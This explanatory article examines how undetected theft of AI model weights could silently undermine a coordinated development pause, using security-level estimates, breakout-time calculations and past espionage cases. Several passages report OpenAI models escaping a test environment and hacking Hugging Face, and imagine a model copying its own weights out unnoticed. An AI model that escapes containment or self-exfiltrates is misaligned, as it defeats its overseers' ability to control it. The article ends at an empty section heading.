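# Undetected theft of AI model weights during a coordinated pause

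## What is a coordinated AI pause, and what are model weights?

A coordinated AI pause is an agreement among several AI developers, or among states, to stop or hold back more capable AI for a time. Its supporters want the time for safety research, legislation or negotiations between rival countries. The agreement only works if the most capable models stay with the developers that promised to hold them back. But a trained model is a set of computer files, which a thief can copy without disturbing the originals. A pause may therefore have already failed even though every party is keeping its word and believes the others' models are secure.

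### Model weights

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, build their models by training them. Software runs through an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts a long list of numbers until they yield good predictions of the next piece of text. These numbers are the model's weights. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage. Later stages shape the model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model.

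Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes weights as "massive matrices", or tables of numbers. They are stored mostly in data centres full of AI chips, but Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the strongest grade of weight security, said that in 2025 some developers' weights were also still on researchers' laptops.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of weight theft by the research organisation RAND, the files for frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their day) have sizes "reaching terabytes" and will grow substantially. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. Sending that much data out of a company's network would be conspicuous, and RAND counts file size as a help to defenders, but the data would also fit on a portable drive.

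Most of a model's cost goes into producing these files, and very little into using them. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are pieces of words. A thief who has the weights still needs computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. In an April 2026 letter to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, US Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley likened stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

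Safety training does not protect a copy either. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) reported that his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars.

Security engineers use the word exfiltration for moving data out of the owner's systems without permission. With weights, this means copying them. The owner's files stay in place, unchanged, and the service to customers runs as before, so the developer can learn of the theft only from traces of the copying or signs that a second copy exists elsewhere. The developer also can't get the copy back. RAND has already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

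### Kinds of pause

The word "pause" covers arrangements that differ in who has promised what to whom. In the simplest, one company withholds a model or delays training the next one. For example, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that from April 2026 Anthropic let only approved partners use Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The partners, roughly 50 organisations including Microsoft, Apple and Google, used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. A company acting alone can end such a restriction when it chooses.

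Several developers can instead agree to stop at the same point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in November 2026, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). Developers would commit to staying below common limits until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he named no starting value. Each company would give up an advantage, expecting its rivals to do the same and nobody outside the group to obtain what they are holding back.

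States can also make the agreement, and proposals of this kind cover much longer periods. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China. He wants a negotiated international slowdown to follow. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

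A pause is coordinated only if developers or states agree to it with one another. A single company's pause is still relevant, because in every coordinated pause, individual developers guard their own model weights.

### Pauses and calls for them in 2026

In 2026 companies mostly paused on their own and called for joint action. OpenAI stopped some of its training after its models hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. That summer employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues replied in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they were not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, but that governments should prepare for it.

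On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. The signatories agreed to set up internal controls and auditing, not to halt development.

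Since then, Anthropic has disclosed that it delayed pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights. The disclosure came in late October, in the filing for its stock market listing. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* put the delay at more than a month. On 30 November Amodei put it at six weeks or more, from November to January, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main purposes were to make the weights more secure and to improve alignment, which is how closely the model's behaviour matches what its makers intend. Amodei added that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

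The pause is partial. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories of the White House Accord met government officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. A full coordinated pause was still a proposal at that point.

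### What a paused developer keeps

A developer that pauses usually keeps the weights, since it may want to resume later, study the model, or keep earning money from it. It often keeps running the model too. For example, about 50 partners had access to Mythos during the months when the public could not use it. Delaying the training of the next model also doesn't affect existing ones. The newsletter essay *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released new versions of its models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, the same month in which it had originally planned to do the postponed training.

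The holding period is the time during which a developer keeps the weights of a withheld model. It might last a few months if one company delays a release, or many years under an international agreement of the kind Lifland wants. The developer has to guard the weights throughout, and a model in use is harder to guard than one in storage. Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all times, and RAND notes that this limits how far its owner can isolate the machines that hold it.

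### RAND's security levels

The usual measure of weight security is a five-level scale from the same 2024 study. Each security level (SL) corresponds to a class of attacker that the developer's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks, such as ransomware and mass phishing |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
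| SL4 | Most moderately resourced operations by states, including leading states for which the target is a low priority |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (plausibly, not certainly) |

In announcing the study, RAND (2024) gave the example of an attacker who tries to find and exploit an existing flaw in the software that runs a model. An amateur, at the bottom of the scale, might have less than a 20 percent chance of success, while the best-resourced state, at the top, might have more than an 80 percent chance. These figures are rounded expert opinion and do not come from recorded attacks.

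RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls for SL3, which a developer could put in place within six to twelve months. For SL5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built site for running finished models, with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. Builders could construct such a site today with proven technology, but its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use, and it could not easily host an ordinary commercial service.

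Outsiders have little to go on when they try to place a developer on the scale. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the safety framework behind Google's Gemini models refers to RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 as standards without specifying the measures that would meet them. The public judgements are therefore estimates by people with some inside knowledge:

- In February 2024 Ladish, who had earlier worked on Anthropic's security team, offered an "informed guess" that most laboratories stood between SL2 and SL3.
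- In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind.
- In mid-2026 the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.
- On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

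One critic in the December report, Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, spoke under her own name. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied how both developers protect their systems, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She considers that level well below what is needed to protect against a state like China.

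None of these estimates is a published audit, and the *Financial Times* report covers only two companies. But over almost three years, none of the estimates has placed the leading developers as a group at SL4, the level at which a developer could expect to stop even a moderate effort by a state. The scale grades how hard the weights are to steal, but not how likely the owner would be to notice a successful theft.

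### Silent failure

If a thief copies a withheld model's weights during the holding period and nobody notices, the pause no longer achieves its purpose, but the parties have no reason to change their behavior. This state is called a silent failure. It lasts at least as long as the discovery delay, the time between the theft and the model's owner learning of it, and some owners may never learn. Security firms publish a related figure called dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before discovery, but they can calculate it only for intrusions that somebody discovered.

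A developer can look for a theft while it is happening or afterwards. Intrusion detection is the continuous monitoring of computers and networks to raise an alarm during an attack. It also produces false alarms, which staff have to sort from real ones. In a compromise assessment, investigators later search records and machines for evidence that an intruder has been in a system or is still there.

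Outsiders already have trouble telling whether a developer has paused at all. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked if there was any way to distinguish Anthropic's delay from a natural gap between training runs. *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that nobody outside can check the dates. Inspectors with access to the company's computers could settle that kind of doubt. Theft is harder to rule out, because even an honest company may not know that its weights have been copied. When Amodei wrote that no security incident lay behind the delay, he could speak only of incidents that Anthropic knew about. The two senators asked the companies whether they would notify the government if they detected or suspected that a foreign actor had copied their weights, but a notification policy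 has no effect until somebody at the company suspects a theft.

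## How would a theft nobody noticed make a pause fail?

A theft of weights makes a pause fail only if the thief gets a copy of the withheld model running on other computers and gains something from it, such as faster AI research. Meanwhile, the pausing parties don't know about the theft, so they keep making decisions based on a wrong estimate of how far ahead they are.

A thief with full access could copy a two-terabyte model in less than half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second. Getting that access is the hard part, although AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that securing weights against foreign adversaries would require a level of security never seen before.

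Once the copy runs on the thief's hardware, the developer can no longer supervise it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic's oversight of the closed system Claude runs on helped it find customers using the model in ways that could support biological weapons development. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2.

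The parties' estimate of their lead affects how long they think they can pause without being overtaken, how much safety work they plan before resuming, and what they offer rivals in negotiations. If the estimate is too high, they can make each of these decisions carefully and still get it wrong.

### A 36-month pause with a theft in month 6

In a hypothetical example, several developers agree to pause for 36 months and to withhold their most capable model. They estimate that a state outside the agreement, using its own staff and models, would need 48 months to build the kind of dangerous system the pause is meant to delay. They therefore expect the pause to end 12 months before that state could build one.

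In month 6, the state copies the withheld model and uses it for AI research. At its old speed, the state would need another 42 months to finish its work. If the copy doubles that speed, the state finishes in 21 months, in month 27, nine months before the pause ends. The parties still think then that the state needs another 21 months.

The result depends heavily on the speed-up:

| Speed of the state's research after the theft | Month in which it has the dangerous system | Time the parties think it still needs in that month |
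|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 | None |
| 1.2 times as fast | 41 | 7 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 36 | 12 months |
| 2 times as fast | 27 | 21 months |
| 5 times as fast | 14 | 34 months |

The state finishes during the pause if the speed-up is greater than 1.4, which is the 42 months of remaining work divided by the 30 months of remaining pause. A smaller speed-up still reduces the parties' margin at the end of the pause. At 1.2, the margin is 5 months instead of the 12 they were counting on. A late theft can also reduce it. If the state steals the model in month 30 and doubles its speed, it finishes in month 39, which leaves the parties a margin of only 3 months.

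The fivefold figure comes from Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which imagines a future model that OpenAI uses internally to make AI research five times as fast. Banerjee thinks stealing such a model would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader, while a model without that effect may be less valuable to steal. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also considers the theft of unreleased models a greater risk than the theft of public ones. In a pause, the unreleased models are the ones developers are holding back.

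The size of the speed-up with a real model is uncertain. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi highlighted in *AI #193* a new sentence in Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic has its own staff, tools and chips to use with the model, so a thief would probably get less out of the same weights.

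### Breakout time

The theft in this example changes what arms control experts call breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability from where it stands now. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond.

The designers of an AI pause could work the same way. They would stop development at a level from which a violator would need more time to reach a dangerous level than inspectors and governments would need to find and stop it. If inspectors take 6 months to find a secret project and governments take another 6 to act, the breakout time has to stay above 12 months. In month 24 of the example, the parties believe the breakout time is 24 months, well above that minimum. With the stolen model doubling the state's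 speed, it is actually 3 months.

Theft of a model is harder to detect than theft of uranium. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, and a theft leaves a gap in them. Copying a model removes nothing, so an inspector who counts chips and data centres gets the same totals before and after the theft. A stolen model that can do AI research also speeds up the violator's remaining work, whereas stolen uranium brings a violator closer to a bomb without making its centrifuges faster. An estimate of the time the violator still needs will therefore be too long if it is based on past progress.

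### Degrees of failure

The damage depends on what the thief does with the copy. If the thief only stores it, the pause still works in the sense that nobody is building anything more dangerous, but its success now depends on the thief's restraint as well as the parties'. A stored copy doesn't wear out, so the thief can wait until it has more chips, and a theft in month 6 might have its first effect in month 30.

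A thief can hack with a stolen model without training a new one, given enough hardware to run it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that leading models were starting to provide a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. He added that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. If a developer withholds a model because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a thief who hacks with it defeats the purpose of withholding it. A pause on building more capable models could still hold, but the thief could also use the copy to break into AI developers and steal more.

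By doing AI research, as in the example, the thief begins to reduce the parties' lead. The pause fails completely if the thief builds a successor, meaning a model more capable than the stolen one, because the pause is meant to prevent such models.

Building a successor requires knowledge that the weights mostly don't contain. Banerjee points out that weights show a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. However, a model trained on a company's internal documents might reveal trade secrets when prompted, and Banerjee suspects that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. RAND warns that the theft of algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient, could save an adversary years of work. These insights are also harder to secure than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and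 people's memories. A thief with both the weights and the techniques is much closer to building a successor than one with only the weights.

### Who has the copy

The example uses a state outside the agreement, but states want different things from a stolen model. Lohn cautions against assuming that China shares the American fixation on having the most capable AI. In his account, China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. It blocks American AI services and, as of April 2026, had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale to it. He says China has mixed incentives to steal American AI, although he has no doubt that it is actively acquiring the technology. Such a state might use a stolen model for hacking, or to improve its own products, without hurrying to build a successor.

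The thief could also be a party to the agreement. It may already have a comparable model, in which case the stolen one adds little. If inspectors visit its data centres, it has to run the copy on hidden chips or disguise the work as something the agreement permits. But the other parties are counting on its restraint, so they are less prepared for its progress than for an outsider's.

Two parties could also cheat on each other at the same time. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In the online discussion of it, one participant considered what would happen if both governments had access to an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence. Each could run it without the other knowing. Two governments that had stolen each other's withheld models would be in much the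 same position, and each would believe that only it was cheating.

A criminal group probably lacks the chips for serious AI research, so it is more likely to use stolen weights for hacking or extortion, or to resell them. Banerjee suggests that another country might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that it would be worth so much if freely available models are only a couple of months behind. A sale would matter to a pause because the buyer could get the model without attacking the developer, so watching that country's hackers would not reveal the acquisition. An extortionist has to tell the developer about the theft, and activists who publish the weights also make it known. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a stolen model because admitting the theft would harm them diplomatically.

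The model could also copy itself out. OpenAI's models had to break out of a testing environment before they hacked Hugging Face, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). To escape for good, a model would also have to copy its weights out and find enough computing power to run on. If it managed this unnoticed, the parties might spend the whole pause studying a model they believed was contained while another copy ran elsewhere.

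### Thieves without enough computing power

The example assumes that the state has enough computing power to benefit from the model. A thief with few chips can run some copies, but speeding up research takes many copies working at once, and the experiments those copies propose also need chips. That thief might get the table's speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2.

Training a successor needs much more. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that has proposed a pause enforced through chip production estimate that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra. It would also have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as running existing models for paying customers. A criminal group could hardly do this, and most states would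 find it difficult. For many thieves, hacking may therefore be the most serious use they could make of stolen weights.

This limit weakens over time. According to RAND, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, as algorithms for language models improved. At that rate, work that needed 100,000 chips at the time of the theft would need about 7,400 of the same chips 30 months later. A pause might slow the trend by stopping some of the research behind it, but a thief short of chips would have good reason to use the stolen model to look for more efficient algorithms.

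### Agreements that limit everyone's computing

An agreement may survive a theft of weights if it relies on controlling chips instead of keeping weights secret. *AI 2040* recommends one such agreement, Plan A. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that the two countries would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gain a decisive advantage.

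Suppose that under such an agreement, the state in the invented example needs 120 months instead of 48, because it has so few chips. After the theft in month 6, it has 114 months of work left and would have to work 3.8 times as fast to finish before the pause ends, compared with 1.4 times under the original estimate. That speed-up would also be harder to achieve, because the state lacks the chips to run many copies of the model. This calculation assumes that the state would need 120 months without a stolen model. If the estimate already includes help from a model about as good as the stolen one, the theft changes even less.

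Under the pause that the researchers describe in Mint, factories would stop making chips suitable for training and instead produce inference-only chips, which can run finished models but are impractical for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips could be set up to run only approved models. A thief could not then run a withheld model on them without getting around the restriction. Older chips would remain useful to the thief until their owners retired them.

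Better algorithms are the main threat to both plans. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that researchers will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres won't prevent this. Another replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. Alexander thinks this leaves a few decades at most. A stolen model that was good at AI research could shorten that time.

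Neither plan is in force. Nautilus reported in November 2026 that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In September they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. A pause under present conditions would therefore depend much more on the weights staying secret than a pause under either plan.

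### Models that rivals would soon match

A theft also matters less if the thief would soon have built an equally good model anyway. In April 2026 Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and The Cipher Brief cites estimates of seven to ten months. Suppose the state in the example would have matched the stolen model by month 12. The copy doubles the state's speed for only 6 months, in which it does 12 months' work. The state reaches the dangerous capability in month 42 instead of month 27. The parties still lose half of their 12-month margin, but the pause runs its full length before the state reaches that capability.

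These estimates compare models that outsiders can observe, and a withheld model may be further ahead. The gap also closes only if the rival keeps developing. A rival outside the pause that will catch up within months threatens the pause even without a theft, and the parties can see this from its releases. A rival that has stopped training new models as promised will not catch up by itself. For that rival, or anyone who steals on its behalf, an undetected copy stays valuable as long as the pause lasts, and it is worth more the more faithfully everyone else keeps the agreement.

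### Does a theft start a race?

The victim's reaction may be a greater worry than the thief. A developer or government that learns of a theft may decide that it has lost its lead and resume development at full speed, with less caution than before. The thief sees this and speeds up too. On this view, a theft ruins a pause by setting off a race, so a theft that nobody notices does no harm.

The victim can react this way only if it discovers or suspects the theft. Until then, it keeps pausing, and the thief has no new race to respond to. The pause then survives if the thief only stores the copy. But in the example, the state uses the model and has a dangerous system by month 27 without any race. If the parties had discovered the theft in month 8, they would have had 19 months to respond. They might have raced, but they could also have looked for the state's project, pressured its government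 or changed the terms of the pause.

A theft could reduce the pressure to race, at least for the thief. A government that fears what a rival's secret model can do might test a stolen copy and find that its fears were exaggerated. But the test might also confirm them, and the government could put the copy to other uses.

### Mistaken suspicion

A pause can also collapse if one side wrongly believes a theft has happened. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A false alarm could destroy that confidence, and so could a rival making honest progress faster than expected.

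Even a weak suspicion of theft can make a government leave the pause. Suppose it values a successful pause at 1, leaving at 0, and staying while a rival secretly exploits its stolen model at −4. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance of such a theft, staying and leaving are equally good, because an 80 percent chance of gaining 1 offsets a 20 percent chance of losing 4. At 25 percent, it is better off leaving, even though it thinks there was probably no theft. The other parties see it leave without a visible reason and may resume development themselves.

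The accused government would struggle to save the agreement because it can't easily prove that it doesn't have a copy of the weights. War on the Rocks compares the planned US–China talks and incident channel to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by improving communication. A government could use such a channel to ask the other about a suspected theft before leaving the pause, but without verification it would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

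## How long have real thefts and intrusions gone unnoticed?

In the 36-month example, the state needs 21 months after the theft to build the dangerous system. The sooner the parties discover the theft, the more of that time they have to respond. Companies that find an intruder usually do so within weeks or months, but some spies have gone unnoticed for more than a year, and a few thefts went undiscovered for several years.

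### Five thefts outside AI

The table gives the earliest access that investigators could establish or estimate. Its last row covers a series of intrusions named after the malware involved, BRICKSTORM. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports the average delay from investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google.

| Case | First access | Discovery | Who discovered it | What gave it away |
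|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic espionage (Klaus Fuchs) | 1941 | 1949 | Codebreakers | Decrypted Soviet telegrams |
| NSA hacking tools (the Shadow Brokers) | Probably 2013 | August 2016, publicly | The public | The group holding the tools put them online |
| SolarWinds | By September 2019 | December 2020 | FireEye, a customer | An unfamiliar phone linked to an employee's account |
| Microsoft signing key | Unknown, but in use by May 2023 | June 2023 | US State Department, a customer | Unusual entries in its email logs |
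| BRICKSTORM | 393 days before discovery, on average | From March 2025 | Victims and their security consultants | In several cases, searches of old backups |

SolarWinds makes software that large organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence tampered with its updates, and about 18,000 customers installed one. The hackers then spied on roughly a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. FireEye, a security company, found them after noticing that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account. *Wired* reported in 2023 that in May 2020 the US Justice Department had already noticed odd traffic from a server running the software and called in outside experts, but nobody realised how extensive the problem was. The hackers kept their access for another six months.

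In the Microsoft case, hackers linked to China had obtained a digital key that let them read customers' email. Like model weights, the key works for anyone who has a copy. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than most customers had, and it alerted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, wrote in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key. The hackers revealed the theft by using the key, and Microsoft might never have found out if they had only stored it.

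The Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in August 2016. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013. The following month Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the NSA had known for years that an employee had left the tools exposed, and that it had watched for other people using them but had seen nobody. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after being attacked with them, which would not be theft in the ordinary sense. In either case, the public did not learn for three years that a second group had them.

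### The atomic spies

The physicist Klaus Fuchs began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from 1944 to 1946. Codebreakers identified him in September 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. By then he had been spying, with interruptions, for about eight years.

His case also shows how an unnoticed theft can distort an estimate of a rival's progress. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one that August, using a design copied from the American plutonium bomb. Espionage probably explains only part of the four-year error. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the Americans would still have overestimated their lead.

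The case of a second Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, shows that discovery and disclosure can be decades apart. Decrypted telegrams led American investigators to him in 1950, and the FBI questioned him the next year. Prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read Soviet messages. The public learned about him only in the 1990s, when the government released the telegrams. A government that discovers a theft of weights through its own spying might keep quiet for the same reason, leaving the other parties to a pause unaware of the theft.

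### BRICKSTORM

The BRICKSTORM intrusions are the closest of the five cases to what an AI developer has to fear. The hackers, who Yoder and colleagues suspect have links to China, targeted technology companies and law firms, among others, and downloaded internal code from several victims. In one intrusion, they planted new malware after the victim had started investigating.

The average delay of 393 days is about 13 months, but one victim took longer to notice. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes an organisation where the hackers were active on 11 April 2024 and still had access on 3 September 2025, almost 17 months later. The true delay may be longer still, because they already had a way in on the first day that investigators could date.

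F5, which supplies companies and government agencies with systems for managing internet traffic, discovered a similar intrusion in August 2025. The hackers took some of the source code for its main product. They had reportedly been inside F5's network since 2023 (Nextgov, *China is using advanced 'Brickstorm' malware against government and IT orgs*, 2025). That would make the delay at least 19 months.

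### What dwell time leaves out

Cases like these become famous partly because they lasted so long, so they can't show what is typical. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers a much broader set of intrusions, which the company investigated in 2025. They went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. If the parties in the 36-month example discovered the theft after 122 days, they would have about 17 months left before the state finished.

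But Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody found. In an invented example, spies break into ten companies. Seven find the break-in, after 30, 60, 90, 122, 200, 300 and 400 days, and three never do. The median of the seven known cases is 122 days, but the median of all ten is at least 250 days. If eight companies had never found the break-in instead of three, most victims would be unaware of it, but the published median would still be 122 days. Nobody knows the real share of intrusions that stay hidden.

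Another problem with using the overall median of 14 days as a guide to stolen weights is that it includes ransomware attacks, which the attackers announce in order to get paid. In 2025, attackers were the first to inform the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases and 14 percent of all cases. Outside parties were the first in another 34 percent of all cases, and victims found the evidence themselves in the remaining 52 percent. A state that steals weights has no reason to announce it, and outsiders have little to notice if the state runs the copy on its own machines. Notifications from attackers and outsiders, which accounted for 48 percent of Mandiant's cases, could therefore be much rarer for thefts of weights, which would leave the developer more dependent on its own monitoring.

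Long delays in discovery also take years to enter the statistics. If a company takes four years to discover an intrusion that began in 2025, Mandiant can't count it before 2029. The Stack reported that when BRICKSTORM became public, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations to find, once they looked, that the hackers had been in their networks for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported that companies might keep uncovering traces for at least two more years.

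Even after discovering an intrusion, investigators may not be able to tell when it began. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't trace how an intruder got in more than a year earlier. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, the logs from the time of entry no longer existed, so a dwell time calculated from the first surviving trace would be too short.

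Dwell time also differs from the time it takes to discover a theft. Spies who want to read email have to stay in a network, but a thief who wants a model's weights could copy them and leave the same day, and the developer might not discover the theft for years. But the thief may first need months inside the network to reach the weights, which would give the developer time to notice the intrusion before the theft.

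### Thefts from AI developers

In the best-documented theft from an AI developer, Google engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. He took more than a thousand files over the following year, according to US prosecutors. The files described Google's AI chips and the data centres and software that train its models. As far as the prosecutors' account shows, they did not include model weights.

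Google first noticed a suspicious upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google did not search his earlier activity until it learned, at the end of the month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then found the older uploads, 19 months after the first one. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding drew attention to himself by seeking investors in public, which an engineer working quietly for a foreign intelligence service would not need to do.

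OpenAI discovered a smaller theft much faster. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied employees' discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but it did not inform the public or the FBI because executives believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had been taken.

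Outsiders therefore learned of the breach more than a year after OpenAI did. In a coordinated pause, the other developers or governments would have to wait for the owner to discover a theft and then to tell them. An owner that expects its partners to leave the pause in response could have a reason to delay telling them.

### The public record on stolen weights

The known leaks of model weights were discovered because someone published the files. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with researchers, a user posted the weights on an online forum. In January 2024, another user posted a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Meta and Mistral could learn of these leaks without detecting the copying itself, because the files were public. A developer would not have this evidence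 if the thief kept the copy private.

None of the publicly known cases involves a state secretly copying a frontier model. There is much more evidence of companies training their own models on another model's answers, which doesn't require access to its weights. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee alleged that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. Their investigation was mostly about American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash using Chinese models, so it could hardly have ruled out a theft of weights. The public can't check the report's classified annex.

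In April 2026, Senators Banks and Grassley sent AI developers letters containing nine questions, with answers due by 20 May. One question was how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to model weights and how that number had changed (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). The senators also wanted to know whether the companies could prevent Chinese spies from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

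On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few thefts of weights were known and that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

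A full set of answers would show how often developers detect attempts and how far the intruders get. But like Amodei's statement about the delay to Anthropic's training, the answers could cover only attempts the companies know about.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

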